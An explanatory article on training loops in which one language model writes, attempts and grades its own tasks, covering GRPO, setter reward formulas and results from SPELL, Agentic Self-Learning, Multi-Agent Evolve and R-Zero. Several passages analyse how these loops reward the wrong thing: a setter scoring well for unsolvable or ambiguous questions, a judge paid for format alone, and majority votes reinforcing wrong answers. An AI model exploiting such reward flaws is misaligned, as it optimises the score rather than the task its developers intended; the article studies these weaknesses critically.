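# Language models that set, attempt and grade their own training tasks

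## What the loop is and where it came from

A language model is a neural network that continues text. Developers usually train one on material that people supply, such as documents to imitate, questions with known answers and ratings of its replies. Since about 2025, several research groups have tried to make the model supply much of that material itself. In the fullest version, one model writes training tasks, attempts them and grades the attempts. A training program then adjusts the model according to the grades, and the cycle starts again. The *task setter* writes the tasks (papers also call this role the proposer, challenger or questioner), the *agent* attempts them (also the solver, responder or policy model), and the *judge* scores the attempts (also the verifier or reward model). A *three-role loop* is a training loop in which one model, or copies of one model, fills all three roles,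 and a *round* is one pass through it.

Suppose the model is prompted to invent an arithmetic problem and writes, "How many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 3 or by 5?" It is then prompted with the problem and answers it eight times. Three of the answers are 47, which is correct. The other five are 53, because the model adds the 33 multiples of 3 to the 20 multiples of 5 without subtracting the six numbers that are multiples of both. The model is then shown the problem with one answer at a time and, without an answer key written by a person, grades each 47 as 1 and each 53 as 0. The training program then changes the model slightly to make the kind of reasoning that led to 47 more likely and the kind that led to 53 less likely.

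### From grades to a changed model

A model's behaviour depends on its *weights*, the billions of adjustable numbers in the network. Given a *prompt*, the text it has to continue, the network assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. A sampling program draws one token, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Because the draw is random, the same prompt can yield different answers.

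*Reinforcement learning* trains a model by scoring its attempts instead of giving it examples to copy. A *policy* is the rule that assigns probabilities to actions in a given situation; for a language model, the policy is the model itself. A *rollout* is one sampled attempt, including any tool calls, and the *reward* is that attempt's score. Training adjusts the weights to raise the average reward, usually with a *policy gradient*. For each rollout, the program computes the small change in the weights that would make that rollout more probable, multiplies it by a number called the *advantage*, and adds up the results. The advantage measures performance relative to a baseline (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026, *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*). The baseline is needed because a reward of 0.7 could be good or bad, depending on what the model usually gets on that task.

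An older method, PPO, commonly trains a second network, about as large as the model, to predict the baseline. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the DeepSeekMath paper introduced in 2024, drops the second network and compares each rollout with the others on the same prompt:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

In the example, the rewards are three 1s and five 0s. The mean is 0.375 and the standard deviation is √(0.375 × 0.625), about 0.484. Each correct rollout gets 0.625 ÷ 0.484 = +1.29, and each wrong one gets −0.375 ÷ 0.484 = −0.77. Software that divides by seven instead of eight when computing the standard deviation gives +1.21 and −0.72. *OR Else* (2026), a paper on policy optimization, lists this choice of divisor among the things the estimate depends on.

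If all eight rollouts are right, every reward equals the mean of 1, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. The same happens if all eight are wrong, or whenever the rewards in a group are equal. The standard deviation is also zero in these cases, so implementations add a small constant to it to avoid dividing by zero.

Between those extremes the weighting is uneven. The *solve rate*, *p*, is the share of rollouts that the judge scores as correct. A correct rollout gets an advantage of √((1−p)/p) and an incorrect one −√(p/(1−p)), so a lone success among eight gets +2.65 and a lone failure −2.65. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this as a bias, because dividing by the standard deviation favours questions on which the answers vary little in correctness. But without the division, questions that the model nearly always fails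 count for less, and a rare success on one of them may be valuable. When the advantages are added up without their signs, a question with one success in eight has 66% of the weight of an evenly split question if the division is kept, and 44% if it is dropped.

GRPO also limits how far one update can move the probabilities, and it usually penalizes the model for moving away from a reference copy. Neither restraint checks whether the grades are correct. If the judge makes the same mistake as the five wrong rollouts and marks 53 as correct, each 53 gets +0.77, each 47 gets −1.29, and the update makes the mistake more common.

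### Why developers want it

The most obvious motive is cost. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Evolve*, describe human-curated datasets as costly and limited in number. Yang, Fu and colleagues note in their survey that human evaluation also gets more expensive as reasoning grows longer, and that graders may need a model's help to find errors in work near or beyond expert difficulty. People cannot do some tasks reliably. Yang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *SPELL*, report that human accuracy falls to 25.1%, close to chance, on the extra-long multiple-choice questions in the reading test LongBench-V2.

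A fixed task set also becomes less useful as the model trains. The model may solve a question in three of eight attempts today and in all eight after more training, and by the formula the question's advantages are then zero. They are zero from the start for a question far too hard for the model. A task setter can in principle keep writing questions between these extremes. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) bases its task setter on this reasoning. It also raises the more speculative concern that if AI ever surpasses human intelligence, it may have little left to learn from tasks written by people.

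Neither motive explains where new information about which answers are right would come from once people stop supplying it. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, reports that demonstrated improvement tends to be greater where the checking signal is stronger. Formal verifiers give the strongest signal, and a model's unaided assessment of itself gives the weakest. This is a correlation in a sample of papers classified by one annotator, so it cannot establish that stronger checking causes the improvement, but it is a reason to ask who or what does the checking in each method below.

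### Ancestors

Self-play in games is the oldest method related to this loop. Checkers and backgammon programs learned this way decades ago. Its appeal is that the opponent improves exactly as fast as the player. The AlphaZero program took the idea furthest. According to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), it started from random play, knowing only the rules of each game, and within 24 hours reached a superhuman level in chess, shogi and Go. However, it relied heavily on those rules to determine without error who had won. Its skill was also specific to the game it trained on. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, notes that an AlphaZero network trained for chess cannot play Go well.

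In *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play*, Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues (2017) had one policy set tasks for another, a role that chess doesn't require. The first policy, Alice, moves through a simulated world, such as a maze with a key, a door and a light switch, and then stops. The second, Bob, must undo what Alice did or, in a world that resets, repeat it. Bob's reward is minus the time it takes. Alice's reward is Bob's time minus Alice's own, with a minimum of zero. Both rewards are scaled by a constant. If Bob fails, its time counts as all the steps left in the episode after Alice's turn. For example, if an episode allows 80 steps and Bob fails a task that took Alice 10, Alice earns 70 − 10 = 60 before scaling. If the task took Alice 30 steps, Alice earns only 50 − 30 = 20. Alice therefore does best by setting the simplest task that Bob cannot yet do.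 In a toy hallway, an Alice that moved at random helped Bob early on but later held it back, because Bob was never set a long journey. The simulator checked each attempt by comparing the state Bob reached with the target.

Language models first took up a different part of the loop, attempting the tasks. In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) had GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, write out reasoning and an answer for each question in a set with known answers. Their program kept only the reasoning that ended in the right answer, trained the original model on it, and repeated the process with the newly trained model. They show that this approximates a policy gradient with a reward of 1 for right and 0 for wrong, in which failed attempts drop out. The method stalls on questions that the model never gets right, so for those the program showed the model the correct answer, had it write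 reasoning that led there, and deleted the hint from the training text. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, the trained model scored 72.5%, against 73.0% for a conventionally fine-tuned model thirty times its size. People had written all 9,741 training questions and the answer key.

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) then did without an answer key by having a model score its own answers to prompts that a different, fixed model wrote.

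In 2025, models began setting the tasks themselves. In Absolute Zero, one model writes programming puzzles and solves them, and a Python interpreter checks both the puzzles and the solutions. R-Zero, from the same year, uses no interpreter. It treats the agent's most frequent answer as correct, so it would have rewarded 53 on the divisibility problem above. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) calls R-Zero the first ungrounded approach of this kind.

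All three roles came together in September and October 2025, first in SPELL. Its single model reads a few documents and writes a question with a reference answer, answers the question with further documents mixed in as distractors, and then judges whether each answer means the same as the reference. It answers each question eight times and gives each answer eight yes-or-no judgments. An answer passes if a majority of its judgments are yes or if a simple text match finds the reference in it. SPELL discards a question's eight answers if they all earn the same reward, because the model can't learn from them. Multi-Agent Evolve, for general questions, and Agentic Self-Learning, built around a search tool, followed a month later. In *Towards Agentic Self-Learning LLMs in Search Environment*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025) call Agentic Self-Learning the first multi-role closed-loop "agentic"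 framework of its kind, a claim that depends heavily on the word "agentic" because SPELL is a month older.

These are small models by current standards. Multi-Agent Evolve trained a model with 3 billion weights, Agentic Self-Learning began with experiments on one with 7 billion, and SPELL used models with 4 to 32 billion. Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026) tested a later variant, *J-Zero*, with task setters and agents of 4 and 8 billion weights. *J-Zero* trains a judge alongside them but starts it from a ready-made scoring model.

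| Family and example | Tasks | Attempts | Scores | Still from outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game self-play: AlphaZero | The opponent's play, from the same program | The program | The rules of the game | The rules |
| Asymmetric self-play: Sukhbaatar and colleagues | Alice | Bob | The simulator | A world that Bob can reverse or the program can reset |
| Training on correct answers: Zelikman and colleagues | A dataset | The model | A match with the known answer | Questions, answers, a few samples of reasoning |
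| Model as judge: Yuan and colleagues | A different, fixed model | The model | The same model | The prompt-writing model, human-written examples, human rankings |
| Task setter with a code check: Zhao and colleagues | The model | The same model | A Python interpreter | The interpreter |
| Task setter with a vote: R-Zero | One copy of the model | Another copy | The agent's most frequent answer | Fixed checks on format and repetition |
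| Three roles, one model: SPELL | The model | The same model | The same model, plus a text match | Documents, the text match |
| Three roles, one model: Agentic Self-Learning | The model | The same model | The same model | A search environment |
| Three roles, one model: Multi-Agent Evolve | The model | The same model | The same model | Grading rubrics; 16 hand-picked starter questions in its leanest version |
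| Task setter and agent with a separate judge: J-Zero | One copy of the model | Another copy | A different model, also in training | The ready-made scoring model |

The last column omits the human input common to every row. People chose the objective and wrote the training program, and the language-model methods all start with a model already trained on a large amount of human text. In descriptions of these systems, "zero data" means that nobody supplies a training set for the loop itself.

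### Shared weights, copies and different models

"One model in several roles" can mean a single network with one set of *shared weights*, where only the prompt determines whether it writes a question, answers it or grades the answer. SPELL, Multi-Agent Evolve, Agentic Self-Learning and Absolute Zero all work like this. The hope is that what the network learns in one role helps it in the others. In a pilot experiment, Sun and colleagues got better results from a judge that shared the agent's weights than from a *frozen judge*, whose weights stay fixed. But training for one role can also crowd out training for the others. SPELL produces 64 judgments for every question it writes, so it has to discard most of them before each update to keep grading from dominating the training. A judge that shares the agent's weights probably also shares its blind spots. Yang and colleagues warn in their survey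 of correlated errors as feedback relies less on independent evidence.

*Separately trained copies* start from identical weights and diverge because each is updated only for its own role. The task setter and agent in J-Zero are such copies. (Alice and Bob nearly fit this description, since they had the same architecture and separate weights in the neural-network experiments.) J-Zero uses this divergence to train its judge. Both copies answer the same task, and the judge learns to prefer the agent's answer because only the agent has been trained to answer. If the task setter and agent shared weights, the comparison would be meaningless, since both answers would come from the same network under the same prompt.

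Using *different models* brings in something the loop did not produce. J-Zero's judge starts as Skywork-Reward-V2, a scoring model built on Llama, while the main experiments train task setters and agents from the Qwen3 family. The scoring model had already been trained to recognize good answers before the first round, so J-Zero is not strictly a three-role loop, and the "zero data" in its title needs qualification.

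## One full round: two systems in which a single model plays all three roles

Agentic Self-Learning and Multi-Agent Evolve appeared eleven days apart in October 2025. Neither has a human answer key to train on. Agentic Self-Learning gives the model a search tool and trains the roles in turn. Multi-Agent Evolve has no tools and trains all three roles in every update.

### Agentic Self-Learning, phase by phase

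Sun and colleagues began with Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, which Alibaba had already trained to follow instructions. In every role the model can search a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, and each search returns three passages. The Wikipedia copy and the search program are the main inputs from outside the model, though people also wrote the prompts.

The round starts with the task setter. In the opening round, its prompt gives a topic and specifies a solvable factual question that requires a search and has a single thing as its answer. The setter looks things up, then writes a question and a reference answer. Sun and colleagues print an example from a later round. The task was to name a common ingredient of baharat, a spice mix, that does not usually go into traditional tavuk göğsü, a Turkish milk pudding made with shredded chicken, and the reference answer was mace. This is not a very good question, because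 the setter's own notes list cloves and black pepper among the spices in baharat, and either would seem to answer it as well as mace does.

First, the judge grades the setter's own answer several times, and the program keeps the question only if the average grade is above a threshold. Sun and colleagues do not give the threshold or any scores for this question, so the numbers in this example are invented. If the judge accepts mace in six of eight gradings, the average is 0.75, which would pass a threshold of 0.5. The program then adds the question to the agent's training set.

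The agent now answers the question eight times, and the judge marks each answer correct or wrong. The judge's prompt contains the question and the agent's answer but not the reference answer, so the judge must use searches to decide whether "cloves" is acceptable. Its verdict therefore depends on what the search program finds. In another printed example, the judge marked an answer about a television character wrong because the retrieved passages did not mention one of the details.

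Suppose the judge accepts five of the eight answers. The setter's reward is the *entropy* of the eight scores, which measures how mixed they are. With *p* as the solve rate, and measured in bits, it is

setter's reward = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

If the judge accepts five of the eight answers, the reward is 0.95. The reward peaks at 1 when the judge accepts half of the answers, falls to 0.54 when it accepts one or seven, and is 0 when it accepts none or all. The setter phase ends once enough questions have passed the filter.

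Next, the program trains the judge. It has stored each of the agent's answers with its score, and it now has the judge grade each answer again several times. A new grade earns a reward of 1 if it matches the stored score and 0 otherwise. If the stored score for "cloves" is "correct" and six of eight new grades agree, training makes those six more likely and the other two less likely. This phase ends when the judge's reward levels off.

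The agent trains last. It writes new answers to the questions in its training set, and the judge's scores are its rewards. The program also uses each question's average score to guide the next round, labelling the question HARDER if the average is above 0.5 and EASIER otherwise.

If the judge again accepts five of the eight answers, our question averages 0.625 and is labelled HARDER. The setter's next prompt contains the question, its answer, a statement that most students got it right, and an instruction to write a harder one. In the second round, the new question must be similar but require new knowledge. From the third round on, the setter makes a question harder by adding a reasoning step, which is how it produced the baharat question.

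The label is crude, since a question the agent answers correctly five times out of eight gets the same label as one it always answers correctly. A more serious weakness is that the prompt presents mace to the setter as the true answer. If a flawed pair gets past the filter, the next question builds on it.

### Where the judge's reference scores come from

The judge's training is the least clear part of the method. Sun and colleagues write that it rests on "rule-based verification", which normally means a check outside the model, such as comparing an answer with a key. But they also write, in describing the setter phase, that the stored scores are the judge's own. If that is right, the judge is learning to agree with its earlier grades. Both statements remain in the version they posted on 21 October 2025, five days after the first. They announced a code release, and the code is a better guide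 than the text to how the judge is trained.

"Rule-based" may mean only that a program compares the new grade with the stored one. That would be accurate, but we still wouldn't know whether the stored grade is right. Or the program may compare the agent's answer with the setter's reference answer, which would make "cloves" wrong and "mace" right. Even then, the model supplies the reference answer, and Wikipedia is the only outside constraint on it.

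Training a judge to match its own grades makes it more consistent, but raises its overall accuracy only if the grade it tends to give is right more often than wrong. Suppose the judge returns "correct" 75% of the time for a certain kind of answer. About 75% of the stored scores for such answers will also be "correct", so a new grade drawn at the same rate matches a stored one with probability 0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625. A judge that always returned "correct" would match 75% of the time, so training pushes the judge towards doing that. Its accuracy on these answers then rises from 75% towards 100% if they are correct, but falls from 25% towards zero if they are wrong.

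### What the search experiments found

Sun and colleagues' pilot experiment, which found that a judge sharing the agent's weights worked better than a frozen one, also tested string matching. This method gave credit if the correct answer appeared word for word in the agent's answer. Both judges gave better results than string matching, plausibly because a judge can accept a correct answer in different words. With the shared judge, the agent's accuracy also kept rising. The experiment suggests that a judge that changes is better than one that doesn't, but it doesn't show whether the judge has to share the agent's weights, because it didn't include a separate judge that was also trained.

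They also had the model generate 1,000, 10,000 or 46,000 search questions and trained an agent on each set, using rewards from a judge. Accuracy rose with the number of questions. A larger set may also have meant more training updates, and the description of the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

For the main comparison, Sun and colleagues used seven question-answering test sets with human answer keys. They compared the full loop with three other methods:

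- Search-R1, which trains a search agent on human-written questions and answers, did best early on, then levelled off and got worse.
- Absolute Zero and R-Zero improved for two rounds and stalled from the third.
- Agentic Self-Learning kept improving from round to round and eventually overtook Search-R1, without any of its human-labelled data.

These results, like those of the two pilot experiments, appear only as charts, so the size of each lead is hard to state. Sun and colleagues adapted the Absolute Zero and R-Zero baselines to search questions themselves. Absolute Zero's Python interpreter cannot check factual answers, such as whether mace belongs in baharat, so the adapted version must have used some other check, which the paper does not describe. The adapted version's plateau is therefore weak evidence about the original Absolute Zero.

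Sun and colleagues also do not explain how they marked the test answers behind their accuracy figures. In one sample answer they print, the agent is asked for a solo artist with a "Beatlesque" career and names both George Harrison and Billy Joel, although the system prompt asked for a short answer such as "Beijing". A string match would give this answer full credit if the answer key were either name, but a careful human marker might not.

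Sun and colleagues measured each of the three roles separately to find out whether all of them were improving. For the setter, they sampled 2,000 questions from every round and had the same fixed model, a trained Search-R1 agent, answer them. Its accuracy generally fell, which they take as a sign that the questions were getting harder. Harder questions may explain part of the drop, but accuracy also falls if more of the questions are ambiguous or have wrong reference answers. For example, a capable agent that answered "cloves" to the baharat question could be counted as having failed a hard question.

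The judge was tested on real test questions, each paired with its correct answer and a wrong answer written by GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model. Its accuracy at telling right from wrong rose every round. This is better evidence because the labels come from outside the loop, and it shows that the judge improved at something, whatever its reference scores were. But GPT-4o-mini's wrong answers may be easier to catch than the agent's own mistakes, because the judge and agent probably share blind spots. The agent's accuracy on the human-written test questions also rose every round. Judge training seems to matter for sustaining this improvement, since without it the setter had drifted by the third cycle into writing questions that nobody could solve.

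### Multi-Agent Evolve, step by step

Chen and colleagues used a smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, and aimed at general questions, including mathematics, common sense and reading. The setter writes a question from scratch or modifies an existing one, and gives no reference answer. The judge scores the question from 1 to 10 using a human-written rubric. Unsolvable or contradictory questions should get 1 to 3, ambiguous ones 4 to 7, and clear, solvable ones 8 to 10. The program rescales the scores to a 0–1 range.

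The agent answers the question five times, and the judge scores each answer from 1 to 10 under a similar rubric, in which any factual or arithmetical error should limit the score to 3. The setter's reward is then

setter's reward = ⅓ quality + ⅓ difficulty + ⅓ format

Quality is the judge's score for the question, difficulty is 1 minus the average score of the agent's answers, and format is 1 if the question is inside exactly one pair of the required tags. Questions with a quality score of at least 0.7 enter a pool, which supplies both the agent's training questions and starting points for new questions.

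The pool's entry rule provides most of the protection against bad questions, because the reward penalizes them only lightly. Chen and colleagues print one question that requires a 15-by-15 grid of numbers in which every row, column and main diagonal adds up to a prime, along with several other constraints. The judge could not tell whether a solution existed and gave the question 4 out of 10. If the agent's attempts at it averaged 0.2, the setter's reward would be (0.4 + 0.8 + 1) ÷ 3 = 0.73. For a clear question with a quality score of 0.9, on which the agent also averaged 0.9, the reward would be (0.9 + 0.1 + 1) ÷ 3 = 0.67. The entry rule would keep the grid puzzle out of the pool, but the setter would still get a higher reward for writing it.

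In the next part of the step, the agent draws a question from the pool and answers it once. Half of its reward is the judge's score for the answer and half is for correct formatting. The judge then draws a question and answer from a store of past attempts and writes an evaluation. Its reward depends only on format, so it can get the full reward even if it gives a wrong answer a high score. The reward is 1 if the evaluation gives exactly one score inside the required tags, 0.5 if it gives several and 0 if it gives none.

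Finally, the program updates the shared weights for all three roles at once. With only one answer per question in the agent's turn, there is no group of answers to compare, as there is in GRPO. The program instead compares each reward with the average for that role:

advantage = (reward − mean reward for the role) ÷ standard deviation for the role

Averaging each role's rewards separately matters because the roles typically earn different amounts. The judge can easily earn 1 for format, so with a single shared average, a good question that earns 0.73 might look like a failure. A drawback is that the agent's answers to easy and hard questions still share one average. An unusually good attempt at a hard question can score below that average, and training then makes the attempt less likely.

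### Multi-Agent Evolve's results

Chen and colleagues tested the model on 22 benchmarks. They used standard software for the coding tests. For the rest, a separate language model with 70 billion weights compared each answer with the answer key.

| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Base model | 55.33 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on 967 questions with answers | 53.87 |
| Absolute Zero | 57.72 |
| Multi-Agent Evolve, 16 starter questions ("zero") | 58.51 |
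| 967 starter questions, every new question modifies one from the pool | 57.11 |
| 967 starter questions, every new question from scratch | 58.18 |
| 967 starter questions, half and half ("half reference") | 59.87 |
| Half reference, no setter training | 57.90 |
| Half reference, no agent training | 57.79 |
| Half reference, no judge training | 57.24 |
| Half reference, no format reward | 59.44 |
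| Half reference, no quality filter | 56.15 |

The improvement of 4.54 points that Chen and colleagues give in their abstract (they call it a percentage) is for the half-reference version, which starts from 967 questions that they took, without the answers, from 14 existing datasets. The zero version relies less on human data. It starts from 16 questions that the model wrote and the researchers picked by hand, and it gained 3.18 points. Its scores on the individual tests average 58.67, slightly more than the 58.51 in the paper, but the difference is unimportant.

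About 60% of the zero version's net gain comes from four tests. Its score on SQuAD, a reading test, rose from 78.20 to 92.28, and it also made large gains on OpenBookQA, Natural Questions and TriviaQA, which cover science and general knowledge. Absolute Zero, which practises only on code, also gained on all four tests and reached 90.85 on SQuAD, and neither system gives the model any documents to learn facts from. It therefore seems more likely that both kinds of training made the model better at giving a direct answer in the expected place than that it learned facts or became better at reading, though Chen and colleagues did not test this.

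The zero version's scores fell on six of the 22 tests, including the graduate-level science questions in GPQA (34.67 to 29.42), LiveBench Reasoning (20.80 to 16.48) and the common-sense test Winogrande (63.53 to 59.48). The half-reference version's scores fell on five, including GPQA and Winogrande again, the school mathematics problems in GSM8K (85.20 to 82.20) and the AMC competition problems (39.76 to 35.54). The average can evidently rise even when scores fall on some of the harder material.

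Multi-Agent Evolve leads Absolute Zero by 0.79 points, but Chen and colleagues ran Absolute Zero for 100 steps, while their settings list 300 for Multi-Agent Evolve. Ordinary fine-tuning is also a weak baseline, since it left the model worse than before. The researchers attribute this to the dataset's small size and wide spread.

When Chen and colleagues switched off training for one role at a time, the average score fell by about 2 to 2.6 points, with the largest drop when the judge was not trained. They conclude that every role is necessary. The judge's result is odd because its only reward is for format. Once it reliably puts one score in the right tags, all its rewards are equal and its advantages are zero, so further judge training should do almost nothing.

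The run without format rewards makes this odder. Removing format rewards from every role would leave the judge with no reward, and so with no training. I would expect that run to do no better than the run without judge training, yet it scored 59.44 against 57.24. Perhaps the judge kept its format reward, or perhaps format rewards for the setter and agent do some harm. Two identical runs might also differ by a couple of points. The paper gives one figure per version, with no repeats, and the answer-marking model ran at a setting that makes its verdicts partly random. More than 60% of the gap between the half-reference version and the run without judge training comes from three of the 22 tests. I would not put much weight on any of the three role ablations until somebody repeats them.

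The evidence for the quality filter is stronger. Removing it lowered performance by 3.72 points, and there is a clear mechanism, because without the filter bad questions enter the pool and the setter writes variations on them. Scores fell most on tests unlike the starter questions. Minerva, a mathematics test, fell from 38.26 to 24.15, and TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, fell from 50.55 to 36.02. Even with the filter, bad questions can get through if the judge rates them highly. One question that scored well was about which of four salt-water recipes is best for gargling with a neutral pH. Two of the options are salt, water and baking soda in slightly different proportions, and it is hard to see how anyone could choose between them.

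### Alternating and simultaneous updates

Training one role at a time, as Agentic Self-Learning does, should make each role's job easier to learn. The setter can look for questions that suit a particular agent while that agent stays fixed. But the setter may also spend a whole phase exploiting some quirk of that agent or judge. In their run without judge training, Sun and colleagues saw rewards drop sharply whenever training switched between the setter and the agent. They regard these drops as healthy, since each role was facing a stronger counterpart.

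Simultaneous updates avoid these jumps, and the difficulty reward in Multi-Agent Evolve always reflects the current agent. However, a question that was hard when it entered the pool may be easy a hundred steps later, and the agent can still draw it. Chen and colleagues report that performance kept improving for more than 250 steps, which they attribute to the quality of the pool and the interaction of the roles. They did not test the same system with alternating phases, so it is unknown how much the schedule contributed.

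The two schedules differ less than they seem to, because the roles share weights. Any update to the network changes its behaviour in every role, whichever role earned the reward. Sun and colleagues say that the other roles are fixed while one trains, but also that all three share parameters. Both can be true only if the program keeps an older copy of the weights for the roles that are not training, and they do not mention one. Without such a copy, training the setter also changes the judge that determines the setter's reward.

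Sharing one model across the three roles may well help. When Chen and colleagues switched off the agent's training, the model still averaged 57.79. That is 2.46 points above the base model, and more than half of the full system's gain. The model had trained only on writing questions and formatting grades, yet it got better at answering. This could be real transfer, where learning what makes a question solvable also helps the model solve it, or it could be the more superficial effect suggested by the SQuAD scores, since every role practises putting the right content inside the right tags.

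There are also signs of interference. The same run scored higher than the full system on GSM8K (86.20 against 82.20) and on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks (56.60 against 53.14). Training the agent to answer questions may therefore have made it worse at some of them, although differences of this size could again be chance. Chen and colleagues also warn that poor prompts or settings can lead the setter to write only open-ended writing tasks, after which the model does worse on most benchmarks. Separate weights would not fully prevent that, since the agent would still be training on the setter's questions. Measuring how much of the harm or benefit comes from sharing would require training the same system with shared and with separate weights, which neither group did.

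## The task setter: how a model is rewarded for good questions

Agentic Self-Learning rewards the setter most when the agent succeeds half the time, whereas the difficulty part of the reward in Multi-Agent Evolve keeps rising until every answer fails. Training makes the setter write more of whatever earns a high reward, and unanswerable questions are easy to write, so a small difference between reward formulas can matter a lot.

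### Why the agent should sometimes succeed

Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0, and the agent is right with probability *p*. The average reward is *p*, so a correct answer is 1 − *p* above the average and a wrong one is *p* below it. The variance, the average squared distance from the mean, is

variance = p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

This variance is 0.25 when *p* is 0.5, 0.09 when *p* is 0.1 or 0.9, and zero when the agent always fails or always succeeds. It measures the differences between attempts that GRPO learns from. It also determines how much the solve rate changes with training. If an update raises the log-odds of a correct answer, log(p/(1 − p)), by a small amount, *p* rises by about p(1 − p) times that amount. For example, adding 0.1 to the log-odds raises a solve rate of 50% by about 2.5 percentage points, but a solve rate of 10% by only about 0.9.

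Questions with a solve rate near 50% are also the most likely to get a mix of right and wrong answers. If the agent makes eight attempts at a question with a true solve rate of 50%, the chance of at least one right and one wrong answer is 99%. At a solve rate of 10% the chance is 57%, and at 1% it is 8%.

None of this proves that a solve rate of exactly 50% is best. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) offers a more formal argument, citing a result that the KL divergence between the agent's policy and an optimal one (a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are) is at least p(1 − p)/(2β²), where p is the solve rate and β sets how strongly training resists change. This expression peaks at 50%, but a lower bound can peak there without the divergence itself doing so. If the optimal policy is the usual one, the current policy reweighted by exp(reward/β), the divergence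 is exactly log(1 − p + p·exp(1/β)) − p/β. With β at 0.01, the penalty setting in R-Zero's training, the divergence is about 49 at a solve rate of 50% and 88 at 10%. The claimed lower bound at 50% is 1,250, so under this definition the expression is only an approximation for large β. There is a strong case for questions of intermediate difficulty, but a much weaker one for aiming at exactly 50%.

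### The formulas compared

| Setter's reward | Where it appears | p = 0 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain 1 − p | Difficulty part of Multi-Agent Evolve's reward | 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 1 − p, but zero at p = 0 | Absolute Zero | 0 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 1 − 2 × (distance of p from 0.5) | R-Zero | 0 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Entropy, in bits | Agentic Self-Learning | 0 | 0.47 | 1 | 0.47 |
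| 4p(1 − p), the variance rescaled | For comparison | 0 | 0.36 | 1 | 0.36 |

A reward of 1 − *p* is highest for an unsolvable question. A setter could earn it by asking for the largest prime number, provided the judge marks every answer wrong. Multi-Agent Evolve has to rely on its quality score and the entry rule for its question pool to guard against this. Zhao and colleagues' Absolute Zero sets the reward to zero when every attempt fails. It also gives −1 to a proposal that is badly formatted or fails the validity checks.

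Absolute Zero's reward favours easier questions than the table suggests, because the program has to estimate *p* from a few attempts. If a question's true solve rate is 10%, the agent has a 43% chance of failing eight attempts in a row, in which case the reward is zero. With *n* attempts, the average reward is (1 − p) − (1 − p)ⁿ. For eight attempts, this peaks at a true solve rate of about 26%, and it is nearly the same at 10% (0.47) as at 50% (0.50). More attempts per question would move the peak towards harder questions.

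In R-Zero, *p* is instead the share of answers that match the most common answer, whether or not that answer is right, so it can never be zero. An unanswerable question earns the full reward of 1 if the agent's answers split evenly between two guesses.

Experiments have given different results on how much the formula matters. *SPICE* (2025), whose setter works from a collection of documents, compared four rewards, including 1 − *p* and one that gives 1 to any question with mixed results. A reward that peaks where the variance peaks performed best on every benchmark. But in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (2025), Chae, Alam and Rastogi put R-Zero's formula into Absolute Zero, and final validation accuracy fell by 2%. They suggest that other parts of R-Zero produce its gains.

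*ANCORA* (2026) gives a reason to distrust single comparisons of this kind. In a run on a test of formally verified programming, an agent trained with a reward that strongly favoured very low solve rates reached 54%, but its score later fell from 49.9% to 17.3% and only partly recovered. With the variance reward, the score levelled off near 58%, and with a third reward, concentrated on a narrow range of solve rates, it reached 62.2%. In later runs with other settings, however, training with any of the three rewards could stay stable for a long time or collapse, and the variance reward sometimes beat the narrow one.

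The filter for training questions may matter more than the reward formula. *Survive or Collapse* (2026) reports that with a strict filter, training stayed stable under every reward tested, including one with no access to correct answers. Without the filter, none of the rewards kept training stable.

### R-Zero

R-Zero directly targets a 50% solve rate and has no outside check on answers during training. Huang and colleagues presented it at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2026. The method starts with two copies of a base model, a setter and an agent, and trains them in turn.

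The setter's prompt asks for a new competition-style mathematics problem that fewer than 30% of advanced high-school students could solve. For each question it writes, the agent, whose weights stay fixed during this phase, gives ten answers. The setter's reward is

setter's reward = max(0, 1 − 2|p − 0.5| − repetition penalty)

To work out the penalty, the program groups the questions in a batch by how many word sequences they share. The penalty for each question is the size of its group divided by the size of the batch. If 32 of 128 questions are close variants and are grouped together, each has a penalty of 0.25. A question without the required tags gets a reward of zero.

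After five updates, the setter writes 8,000 candidate questions. The agent again answers each one ten times, and its most frequent answer becomes the *majority-vote label*, which the program treats as correct. The program keeps a question only if between three and seven of the ten answers match the label. The agent then trains for 15 updates, with a reward of 1 for each answer that matches the label and 0 for any other. This ends the round.

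The filter is meant to remove questions that are too easy or too hard, and it also removes those on which the agent's answers are so scattered that the question is probably ambiguous. But it discards every question on which eight or more answers agree, and those labels are the most likely to be right. On the divisibility question from the first section, five of eight answers were 53, so under a vote the agreement rate would be 62.5% and the filter would keep the question. The setter's reward would be 0.75, the same as for the true solve rate of 37.5%, because the formula is symmetrical around 50%. The agent would still train on 53, which is the wrong answer.

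Average scores on seven mathematics benchmarks rose in every round, for all four models that Huang and colleagues tried:

| Model | Before training | Untrained setter | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 42.58 | 44.36 | 48.06 | 48.44 | 49.07 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.18 | 51.87 | 53.39 | 53.84 | 54.69 |
| OctoThinker-3B | 26.64 | 27.51 | 27.76 | 28.20 | 29.32 |
| OctoThinker-8B | 36.41 | 36.98 | 37.80 | 38.23 | 38.52 |

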